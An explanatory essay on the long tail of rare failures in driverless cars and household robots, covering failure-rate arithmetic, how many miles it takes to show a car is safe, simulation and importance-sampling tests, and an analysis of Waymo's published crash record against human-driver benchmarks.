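# Rare Failures in Driverless Cars and Home Robots

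## Why common situations are mastered first and rare ones last

Driverless cars and household robots work among people, in places their makers didn't build and don't control. Engineers usually teach these machines to handle ordinary situations fairly early, then spend years on the unusual ones, which may cause most of the harm. Cars have the longest record of this. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has put cars in 15 US cities, and according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), they keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for. Other companies now hope to bring general-purpose robots into homes, where nobody has a comparable record yet.

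How far a home robot is from being safe to leave alone depends on its success rate, how often it does the job and what happens when it fails. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, the amount of use, which is measured in miles for a car and in hours, chores or meals for a robot. In a household that eats three meals a day, a robot that clears the table correctly nine times in ten fails about twice a week. Engineers count improvement in nines. Each added nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. With two nines, the robot fails about every five weeks, and with three, about once a year.

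Severity is how much harm a failure does. Dropping a fork and leaving a carving knife on the floor beside a crawling child are both failures, but the knife could do much more harm. A robot that is 99.9% reliable may be worse to live with than one that is 99% reliable if its one failure a year is leaving a knife near a child.

Exposure to rare failures also grows with the number of machines. Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, quotes Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, on what happens when all of a city's traffic lights go out. If 98% of 1,000 robotaxis get it right, 20 cars are in trouble at once.

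### Edge cases and the long tail

The long tail is the many situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. On a graph of situations ordered from most to least frequent, they form a long, low strip on the right. An edge case is a situation, or a combination of ordinary things, that a system's training covered poorly or not at all, whether or not a person would find it odd. Koopman proposes a similar definition in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), though in everyday usage an edge case is simply something odd. High-visibility vests are an edge case for a car if the vehicles that gathered its training data avoided building sites. Koopman's team once tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

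An edge case can consist entirely of familiar things. Any decent training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a person is resting a hand on the fixed pole of a stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker flips the sign to "slow". The objects are the same in both scenes, but the right behavior depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground. Such combinations multiply quickly, since 100 ordinary things make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Most of these groups need no special handling, but a tester can't tell in advance which ones do. Road works are especially prone to this problem because, according to *Dash2Sim* (2026), a project that turns dashcam videos into driving simulations, they bring together unusual objects, lane closures that contradict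 the map, and people directing traffic by hand.

Koopman goes further and argues that every mistake by a driverless car is an edge case by definition, except those caused by equipment faults. He expects objections. A fair one is that engineers can't use the term to predict failures if they can only find out what the training lacked by watching the car fail. A system can also have plenty of examples and still learn the wrong thing from them. It is more useful to define an edge case as a situation that training covered poorly, because an engineer can look for poor coverage before an accident.

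Even a large body of training data can miss important events because they are so rare. Koopman compares the problem to a lottery. Someone who records the results of a million Powerball tickets will probably see no prize of $1 million or more, although those are the prizes people buy tickets for. Severe crashes are about as rare per mile driven as those prizes are per ticket.

### A worked example with 10,000 situations

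A machine that has mastered only the common situations can handle most of what it encounters. Suppose that a robot's work contains 10,000 types of situation, and that the k-th most common occurs in proportion to 1/k, so the second type occurs half as often as the first and the hundredth a hundredth as often. The sum of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/10,000 is about 9.79, so the most common type accounts for 1/9.79 of all encounters, or about 10%. The top 100 types account for about 53%, the top 1,000 for about 76% and the top 5,000 for about 93%. The other 5,000 types make up the remaining 7%.

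A robot that masters the 10,000 types of situation in order of frequency will have mastered about 3,760 of them by the time it succeeds nine times in ten. The other 6,240 or so take a long time even to come up, since the rarest occurs about once in 98,000 encounters.

So far we have treated every failure as equally harmful. Now suppose a failure in one of the 5,000 rarer types does ten or a hundred times as much harm as a failure in one of the 5,000 more common types. The table shows the harm remaining at each stage, as a share of the harm a machine that failed at everything would do.

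| Types mastered, commonest first | Encounters handled | Harm left if all failures are equally severe | Harm left if the rarer half is 10 times as severe | Harm left if the rarer half is 100 times as severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53% | 47% | 68% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 24% | 53% | 90% |
| 3,760 | 90% | 10% | 45% | 89% |
| 5,000 | 93% | 7% | 43% | 88% |

The nine-in-ten robot has got rid of 90% of its failures and, in the last column, 11% of the harm.

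The 1/k pattern is an assumption. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) shows that it reasonably approximates word frequencies in text, but nobody has a full count of the types of situation on a road or in a kitchen. The severities in the table are also made up, and many rare situations are harmless.

The shape of the tail matters a great deal. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary cases in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles. In one, the surprises come from 100 types, each of which turns up every 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, engineers have seen each type about ten times and, with luck, have fixed them all. In the other, the surprises come from 100,000 types, each of which turns up every 100 billion miles. The same billion miles reveal 1% of them,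 and fixing that 1% moves the car from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million. At the start of testing the two cars have identical failure rates. (How many miles it takes to prove a low failure rate is a separate, statistical problem.)

Real driving logs fit the general picture but don't establish the exact shape of the distribution. To build *WOD-E2E*, a Waymo dataset, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.39 million miles of logs for difficult situations such as road works, cyclists, and animals or furniture in the road. Automatic filters picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of that, which leaves 0.03% of the driving, or very roughly one mile in 3,000. The figure depends on the filters, and it measures how often driving gets unusual, not how often a car fails. It does show that when a company sends cars out to collect more data, almost all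 of each extra hour is ordinary driving.

### Why learning makes it worse

Much driving software now learns from examples. Training adjusts the software to lower its average error over those examples, but rare disasters barely affect that average. In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) describe a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road, facing oncoming traffic. If such a scene has probability p and the system gets it wrong every time, this adds only about p to the average error. When p is one in a million, reducing the error in ordinary driving by a millionth improves the average as much as handling the motorcyclist correctly every time.

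Both men lead Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and their essay promotes Meteor, an in-house tool that looks for rare failures. They therefore have a commercial reason to say that plain data collection isn't enough, but their point about averages doesn't depend on the product, because it follows from what an average is.

Rare types also supply few examples, and training on common types interferes with learning them. In a companion essay, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) analyze a toy network. Nine in ten of its training examples belong to one common type, which has two equally correct answers, just as a driver may properly slow down or change lanes. Each example shows only one of the answers and pushes the network toward it. These pushes cancel on average but leave a random drift that grows with the square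 root of the number of training steps. The useful push from a rare type grows in proportion to p times the number of steps, where p is that type's share of the training examples, so it stands out from the drift only after a number of steps proportional to 1/p². A type that is ten times rarer therefore needs a hundred times as much training.

That is a simplified model from an interested party, but academics reached a related result earlier. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, considered training in which only a small fraction of examples carries any information about safety. Each training step estimates the direction in which to adjust the network. Under a simplifying assumption, the variance of that estimate is larger by a factor of at least one over that fraction than it would be with the informative examples alone. If one example in a million is informative,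 the variance is at least a million times larger. Training on only the informative examples would avoid this, but Liu and Feng point out that somebody first has to identify them, and that the network needs near misses as well as crashes.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua of Mobileye calculate that a hundredfold cut in error would need 10²⁰ times as much data, but the "Chinchilla" research on language models that they cite does not support this figure. They take from it the claim that error falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data raised to a power smaller than 0.1. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a re-analysis of that research, gives the original exponents as about 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. With an exponent of 0.28, the same cut would need about ten million times as much data, which no company is going to collect either.

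Measurements on actual driving fall between the two. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained models on up to 4 million stretches of driving and found an exponent of 0.188. At that rate, it takes about 40 times as much data to halve the error, meaning the distance between the path the software predicted and the path the human driver took. In simulation, where the software's own choices changed what happened next, safety scores improved quickly at first and then more slowly. In a similar study at NVIDIA, *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) estimated that a small model trained on 8,192 hours of driving would need about 4,000 more hours to predict paths 1% better, 29,000 more for 3% and 273,000 more for 5%.

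Neither result is a fixed limit. When Naumann and colleagues made their model 1.7 times as large, it needed about 3,000 hours of data to match the smaller model's accuracy. The training method also matters. Kunstner and Bach studied exactly the 1/k pattern in a simple model that predicts the next word. With the simplest training method, a rough solution took few steps, but the number of steps needed for an accurate one grew almost in proportion to the number of word types. With a method closer to what most developers use, the number of steps grew only with the square root of the number of word types.

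Choosing which examples to add also works better than simply adding more. Zheng and colleagues picked two types of situation that their model handled badly and doubled the examples of each, holding the total amount of data constant. Error in those situations fell by 9.7% to 16.9%. Quadrupling the examples cut it by 22.8% to 32.9%. The additions came to a few hundred or a few thousand examples, whereas by the exponent above, lowering the average error by about 12% would require doubling the entire dataset.

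This works only for types that somebody has already noticed. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua believe the tail is huge but can be listed, given software that names each class of failure, finds or generates more examples of it, and feeds them back into training. Koopman thinks the number of edge cases is practically infinite. He expects generated data to help but not to be enough, which is partly why he puts his hopes in remote human assistants instead. According to *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, generated scenes may cluster in a narrow subset of rare cases, and researchers still have no standard way to measure how much of the tail those scenes cover. The disagreement over which of Koopman's two imaginary cars matches reality therefore remains unresolved.

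### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, recalled an early Waymo ride in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Around 2014, a friend at Waymo took him for a drive around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close, but it took many more years. He calls this the gap between demo and product, and he thinks it is widest where failures have the most serious consequences. A single perfect ride is weak evidence of reliability, because a car that fails on one ride in ten will still give nine out of ten visitors a perfect ride.

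Karpathy calls the work in between the "march of nines". A demo that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and each additional nine takes as much work as the last. He estimates that his team got through two or three nines in about five years at Tesla. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has suggested that the later progress is harder. In January 2026, he predicted that Nvidia would find it easy to reach 99% but "super hard" to solve the long tail, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Shrugs Off Nvidia's Alpamayo Hype, Says Tesla Is Already There*. Nvidia is a competitor, so Musk had a reason to make its remaining work sound difficult.

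Karpathy's observation that each nine takes equal work comes from his experience at one company and is not a law. In the example with 10,000 types, the first nine takes about 3,760 types, the second another 5,310, and the third only about 830, because the list is finite. With Koopman's 100,000 surprises, a billion miles of testing and repair lowers the failure rate by just 1%. Where error falls as a power of the amount of data, each nine multiplies the data needed by a constant factor, which is far worse than adding a constant amount. At the exponent that Zheng and colleagues measured, a tenfold cut in error takes about 200,000 times as much data, though this is only an illustration because their error is a distance between paths and not a rate of failure. On any curve of that kind, the work per nine stays constant only if a team keeps finding better ways to learn from each mile.

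## How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

The safer a car is, the more driving it takes to prove that its failures are rare. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US policy institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how much driving a proof would take. By then, the 55 test cars of Google's driverless project (later Waymo) had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves. Kalra and Paddock started from a human benchmark, the rate at which people cause or suffer the same harm over the same exposure. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles.

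### The 3/r rule

Suppose a car has the same small chance r of killing someone on every mile. Its chance of driving one mile without a death is 1 − r, and its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for small r is very close to e^(−rn). The test has to be so long that a car no better than the benchmark would have at most a 5% chance of a clean run. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives

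n = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r

When r is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million miles. If the cars drive that far without killing anyone, either their death rate is below the benchmark or they have had luck that occurs at most one time in 20. Statisticians call this 95% confidence. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the cars are safer than people, because that probability also depends on what was known about the cars beforehand.

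The 3 in the rule comes from choosing 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the multiplier is 4.6 and the required distance is about 420 million miles. For 50%, a level that car makers sometimes accept for components, the multiplier is 0.69 and the distance is 64 million miles.

A fleet that is safer than the benchmark can easily fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. Over that distance, a fleet that exactly matched the benchmark would cause three deaths on average, and a fleet twice as safe would cause 1.5. The safer fleet would have only about a 22% chance of causing no deaths, so it would fail the test nearly four times in five. A test that allows one death has to run for about 4.7/r miles, or 435 million, where r is the benchmark's death rate per mile. A test that allows two deaths has to run for about 6.3/r miles, or 578 million.

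### Showing that a car is better than people

Estimating a fleet's death rate takes far more driving than showing that the rate is below some limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate within 20% of the true rate would require enough driving for about 96 deaths to occur, which is 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers.

Showing that cars beat people by a set margin is harder still. If h is the human rate and λ the cars' true rate, the required distance is

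n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(h − λ))²

The 1.645 gives a car that is no safer than human drivers at most a 5% chance of passing, and the 0.842 gives a car that really is safer an 80% chance. For cars that are 20% safer, n is about 11 billion miles. Dropping the 0.842 reduces n to 5 billion, but a car that is 20% safer would then fail half the time. Because the formula squares the gap between the two rates, small improvements take far more miles to prove. Cars that are 5% safer would need 215 billion miles, while cars that halved the death rate would need roughly 1.1 billion.

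Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so they take less driving to compare.

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than people's, from a run without failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
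| Rate lower than people's, if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of passing) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. These time estimates are now more outdated than the mileages. A fleet of 3,000 cars on the same schedule would cover 275 million miles in five months, though 11 billion would still take 17 years. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a driver by February 2026, which exceeds every figure in the injury and crash columns but none in the deaths column.

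Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could finish such a test of the death rate before selling its cars. They suggested pilot services in which companies, insurers, government and consumers share the liability, and regulations that change as evidence comes in. A later RAND piece, *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, adds that cars in widespread use would travel more miles and improve sooner. That is probably true, but passengers would face the risk while the death rate is still unknown, as would pedestrians who never agreed to it.

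A weaker safety standard would also take fewer miles to meet. If the public would accept cars up to 20% more dangerous than human drivers, and the cars were in fact 20% safer, the formula gives about 2.8 billion miles, a quarter of the distance needed to show that they are safer. Kalra and Paddock mention this kind of test but don't work it out.

### Where the assumptions fail

The 3/r rule depends on three assumptions that don't hold for a real fleet: every mile carries the same risk, the software never changes, and the test roads resemble the roads the cars will later use.

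Risk varies with the hour, the weather and the street. Failures can also cluster because every car in a fleet runs similar software, as in Koopman's example of the failed traffic lights. A million miles driven by 1,000 cars on a few ordinary weekdays provide less information than a million miles driven over a year that includes storms, parades and power cuts, but both count the same in the formula.

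The human death rate also changes from year to year. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety agency, gives 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles in 2014, 1.38 in 2021 and 1.10 in 2025. A driverless car would have needed 217 million miles without a death to show that it was as safe as human drivers in 2021, and would need 272 million to show the same for 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate at 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, though the first quarter is usually the safest of the year.

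Companies also revise their software often, and strictly speaking the mileage count restarts with each version. Suppose a fleet drives 20 million miles between updates and kills nobody. For that version, the rule shows only that the death rate is below 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. Engineers can count earlier miles if they believe that an update fixed one thing and changed nothing else. If the software learns from examples, they need evidence for that belief, because retraining can change how a car behaves in scenes that the new examples didn't include.

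Testing on unrepresentative roads can make a dangerous car look safe. A car might cause 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles on clear roads and 60 in heavy snow. If 1% of all driving is in heavy snow, the car's overall rate is about 1.1, no better than people's. If the company tests it only on clear roads, it has a 25% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, although the rule was meant to limit that chance to 5%. The required mileage also depends on the state. NHTSA estimates that the human rate in 2025 ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, so a car would need about 640 million miles under the same rule in Rhode Island and 190 million in New Mexico.

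Even the human count is uncertain for injuries and minor crashes, because many people never report a minor crash. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock adjust to 103, and 190 reported crashes, which they adjust to 382. If a company logged every minor crash its cars had and compared the total with the reported crashes of human drivers, its cars would look about twice as bad as they are.

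### Estimating how much is still unseen

A fleet's mileage doesn't directly show how many kinds of trouble its cars have yet to meet, but the Good–Turing estimate shows roughly what share of future encounters will be of a new kind. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of encounters so far. The statistician I. J. Good published the estimate in 1953 after working with Alan Turing on wartime codes.

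This is because taking an encounter out of the log leaves none of its type behind only if that type occurred just once. The share of one-off encounters is therefore the share that would have been new to a car that had seen everything else in the log.

Suppose a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual encounters, and 40 types appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next unusual encounter will be of a new type is 40/10,000, or 0.4%. If the fleet has 1,000 unusual encounters a day, about four of tomorrow's will be of a type it has not logged before.

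The same count could distinguish Koopman's two imaginary cars. After a billion miles, each has logged about 1,000 surprises. The car with 100 types of surprise has met almost every type several times, so the estimated share of future surprises that will be new is close to zero. For the car with 100,000 types, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are one-offs, so the estimate is 99%. The estimates already differ after 100 million miles, at about 37% and nearly 100%. Any company with detailed logs could make this estimate, provided it keeps recording a type of surprise after its engineers have fixed it.

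The estimate depends on what someone decides to count as a type, though. If a dog in the road and a large dog in the road are separate types, the log will contain more one-offs and the estimate will rise. Very small shares are also difficult to measure. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case squared error is about 0.61 divided by the number of encounters. With 10,000 encounters, the square root of that is about 0.8 percentage points, twice the 0.4% in the example. The actual error is usually much smaller when most encounters are of familiar types, but an engineer can't rely on it being small enough to rule out an unseen share of one in a million.

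A single sighting is also not enough to learn from. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to the share of encounters whose types have appeared fewer than a chosen number of times, so engineers can set a minimum amount of experience below which a system should decline to act. None of these versions accounts for severity, so an unseen 0.4% could consist of harmless encounters, such as people in odd hats, or dangerous ones, such as fallen motorcyclists.

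### Concentrating the test on dangerous moments

Liu and Feng call the shortage of informative examples in ordinary driving data the "curse of rarity". It slows testing as well as training, and they point out that it gets worse as cars become safer, because there are fewer dangerous events to learn from. In an earlier version of their paper, they note that some commentators want driverless cars to be as much as 100 times safer than people. That would mean about one death in 10 billion miles, and the 3/r rule would then require 30 billion miles without a death.

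They also argue that the main problem is rarity and that the shape of the long tail isn't essential. This is right for the 3/r rule, which uses only the overall rate. It is less convincing for repairs, as Koopman's example of two cars shows.

Liu and Feng propose three solutions, each with known difficulties. Engineers can train on more rare events, but the usual methods for lopsided data handle about 1,000 common examples for each rare one, and in driving the ratio often exceeds a million to one. They can build systems that reason better from little data, as people do when they learn to drive in under 100 hours, but the large language and vision models that might supply this ability sometimes produce false information. They can also avoid dangerous situations by making cars drive defensively and adding sensors at the roadside, but the extra data take time to combine and can lead to worse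 decisions.

A more direct way to test a car is to make dangerous moments happen more often and then correct for the increase. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated cars to surround the car under test and, at chosen moments, cut in on it or brake. The correction is called importance sampling. If the simulator makes a dangerous cut-in 1,000 times as likely as it is in normal traffic, a resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. To train the surrounding cars, the team discarded the uneventful moments and kept only those where a crash was possible. In one trial this removed over 99% of the data, and training succeeded where the ordinary method had made no progress.

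On a simulated two-lane highway, estimating the crash rate to within 30% took about 91,000 short tests instead of 190 million. Crashes occurred in about three tests per 1,000 when the surrounding cars behaved badly, compared with 1.6 per 10 million in normal simulated traffic. After the correction, the two methods gave consistent crash rates. Feng and colleagues then put a real Lincoln on two test tracks in Michigan and fed simulated traffic to its software. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that normal traffic would have required more than 20 million on each.

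The correction works only if the simulator can produce every event that could cause a crash, and only if the engineers know how often each one happens in real traffic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of crashes from cut-ins will be about half what it should be, however many tests the engineers run. The simulation covered only moving vehicles and the layout of the road. It left out weather, for instance, though the team thought they could add it with more data. A mattress on the highway would have had a probability of zero, so weighting the results could not have accounted for the crashes it might cause.

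### Simulators and collections of rare scenes

Newer simulators can generate objects like the mattress. In February 2026, Waymo introduced its World Model, which builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system trained on a huge range of videos to generate interactive scenes. Waymo's version produces camera images and matching readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Engineers can type a request for snow or an elephant, move the other cars around, or rerun a real drive with the Waymo going ahead instead of yielding. They can also convert ordinary dashcam video into a scene as a Waymo's sensors would record it. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex. NVIDIA has built a similar simulator, OmniDreams, also partly to cover rare events that nobody has recorded.

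With such a tool, a company can put its software through a rare scene thousands of times without endangering anyone. But Waymo published its examples without any figures for how well a car's performance in the simulator predicts its performance on the road. The harm a car does per mile depends on how often each situation arises, how often the car fails in it and how severe the failure is. A simulator can help estimate how often the car fails and, up to a point, how severe the failures are. But even with perfect pictures, it can't show how often a driver meets a truck facing the wrong way, which still has to be counted on real roads.

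Collections of real scenes avoid the question of realism. Xu and colleagues drew 4,021 short clips from Waymo's logs. For a key moment in each of 479 clips, trained raters gave three possible paths for the next five seconds a score from 0 to 10. A driving model does well if its path is close to one that the raters liked. Models' scores on this test agreed only loosely with the usual measure, the distance between the model's path and the one the car took. One model had one of the smallest distance errors but a much lower score than most of the other models. This is a reason for caution about the scaling studies described earlier, which measured error by distance.

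The ratings barely penalize a rare failure, because the lowest possible score is 4, even for a path that turns right where every rated path turns left. A model that scored 8 on 99 clips and proposed something disastrous on the hundredth would average 7.96. The models also only propose a path, whereas in a responsive simulator their choices would affect what happened next.

The choice of clips matters more for the long tail. Waymo's team sorted the logs into 11 categories and wrote rules for what to look for in each. Those rules relied on labels from software that detects and tracks objects. If that software doesn't detect a worker in a yellow vest, a rule about pedestrians won't select the scene, so the collection may leave out an important failure. Reviewers also picked some scenes by hand, which helps with the failures they noticed.

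Simulated testing faces a similar standard objection, that a simulator contains only the rare events its makers think of or its data allow it to generate. Waymo replies that Genie 3 has learned from far more than Waymo's own driving and can therefore generate events that no Waymo car has encountered. This is an advance over simulators trained only on a company's logs. But somebody still has to request the elephant, which is easy to think of. Combinations of ordinary things, such as a hand resting on the pole of a stop sign, are harder because nothing about them seems strange, so nobody would think to request them.

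Running the Good–Turing estimate on simulated scenes wouldn't reveal the gap. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical study of discovery by AI, explains that the estimate applies only to the source of the samples. A simulator that had run out of new scenes would score close to zero, no matter how many real road situations it lacked. A company could measure the gap better by logging the next 1,000 surprises its cars meet in traffic and checking how many the simulator had already produced. At Koopman's rate of one surprise per million miles, that would take a billion miles of real driving.

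## Waymo's crash record over 271 million driverless miles

Waymo is the only robotaxi company in the US that publishes enough driving data for outsiders to compare its cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles on public roads with no human driver in the car. The figures cover Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety data page, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. This is the strongest evidence so far that driverless cars can reduce serious injuries and deaths as well as minor crashes.

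| Crashes that caused | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer (55 crashes) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer (841 crashes) |
| An airbag to deploy in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer (357 crashes) |
| An airbag to deploy in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% fewer |

The top row is based on very few crashes. A reduction of 55 crashes, or 95%, implies that Waymo had about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The rates for each city imply two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. A fleet that averaged anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 serious crashes over this distance could plausibly have had three, so the true reduction could be as low as 85%, which would still be a very large improvement, or as high as 99%.

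The evidence from single cities is weaker. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two driving the same miles, so a fleet no safer than them would still have had roughly a 15% chance of having none.

### How the comparison works

Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports that companies running driverless cars in the US must file with NHTSA under the Standing General Order. It requests police records for the worst crashes and counts a crash as serious only if the police recorded a death or an incapacitating injury. For human drivers, it uses state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the same areas, limited to passenger vehicles and excluding freeways.

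The Waymo and human crash rates both measure crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile. When two human drivers collide, both cars count because the human total includes the miles of both. Waymo's total includes only its own cars and their miles. Dividing human crashes by human miles would understate the human rate by more than 40% and make Waymo look worse than it is.

Waymo also adjusts the human benchmark for where its cars drive within each area. Suppose people crash six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs. If Waymo drives half its miles in each, the benchmark is four, even if most human driving takes place in the suburbs.

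The last adjustment is for unreported crashes. NHTSA researchers estimate that the police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury count by nearly half. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, and the estimate of 841 avoided crashes would fall by roughly 330. The correction is reasonable, because Waymo has to report injuries that an ordinary driver might not. But when Waymo announced in September 2026 that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, and called the data "unequivocal", the figure was an estimate that depended on a national survey. Waymo doesn't correct the human figures for serious-injury or airbag crashes for underreporting, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

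Waymo's researchers had already published studies using the method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, the first covering 7.1 million miles and the second, in 2025, covering 56.7 million. The later study split crashes into 11 types, and the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026).

### Which crashes the cars avoid

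| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% fewer |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% fewer |
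| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's reduction was smallest for front-to-rear crashes, which now make up almost half of its injury crashes. For those that set off an airbag, the reduction was 41%. Other drivers seem to cause most of the remaining front-to-rear crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, covered Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, through 2024. It found that Waymos ran into the car ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymos from behind 40% less often, though chance could explain that difference.

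Jang looked at all US driverless fleets' rear-end crashes that caused a significant injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. The driverless car hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind. Among human drivers, the ratio is one to one. A car that brakes abruptly could cause others to hit it from behind without appearing to be at fault. If Waymos often did this, other drivers should rear-end them more often than they rear-end human-driven cars, but Teoh and colleagues found no sign of that.

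Intersections account for 389 of the 841 avoided injury crashes. People crash there because they run a red light, misjudge a gap or look at a phone, none of which is rare. Human drivers evidently do much of their harm in common situations, whereas the worked example with 10,000 situations assumed that failures in the rarer half did more harm. A car that stays sober, attentive and within the speed limit can therefore prevent a large share of severe crashes before its makers have solved the problem of rare situations.

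The record also shows the most harm that Waymo's own rare failures can have done so far. Any crash in which one of its cars misread a strange scene and hit somebody hard is counted among the three.

### Weak points and Waymo's replies

Quartz reports that critics want more independent evaluation because much of the safety evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Waymo replies that its crash reports are public and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

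Teoh and colleagues used a different and more useful method. They read the crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cars' expensive sensors and company branding. Waymo had 64 crashes that met that test in 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

However, the two analyses disagree about San Francisco. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles there, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Teoh and colleagues, who did not correct for unreported crashes or for where the cars drive, found 1.27 in San Francisco and 1.33 in Phoenix. Removing Waymo's correction for unreported crashes lowers its Phoenix figure to 1.33 as well, but its San Francisco figure only falls to about 4.6, still more than three times Teoh and colleagues' estimate.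 Most of the remaining gap is probably due to geography, because Waymo weights its benchmark toward the busy streets its cars use, while Teoh and colleagues included the whole urban area.

This affects the main result, because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 58 serious crashes expected from human drivers. If San Francisco's benchmark for serious crashes were too high by the same factor, the expected total for the five areas would be about 35 instead of 58, and Waymo's reduction would be 91%. The exact percentage is uncertain, but only a far bigger error would remove the advantage.

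Driverless crashes injure people less often partly because some of the cars are empty. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, but 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS study had nobody aboard. Jang examined driverless crashes above the same severity threshold and found that someone was injured in 28% of them, compared with 66% for human drivers. When the driverless car had passengers, the share was 44%. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. That is a good answer for crashes in general, but it doesn't show how many serious injuries were avoided because the seats were empty.

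The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as old cars with few safety features. Teoh and colleagues caution that having fewer crashes than this group doesn't make a fleet "safe". Waymo says it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, which is a fair comparison but not the only one. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re, it also compared its insurance claims over 25 million miles with those of people driving recent models. Waymo's injury claims were 90% lower than theirs, and 92% lower than those of drivers in general.

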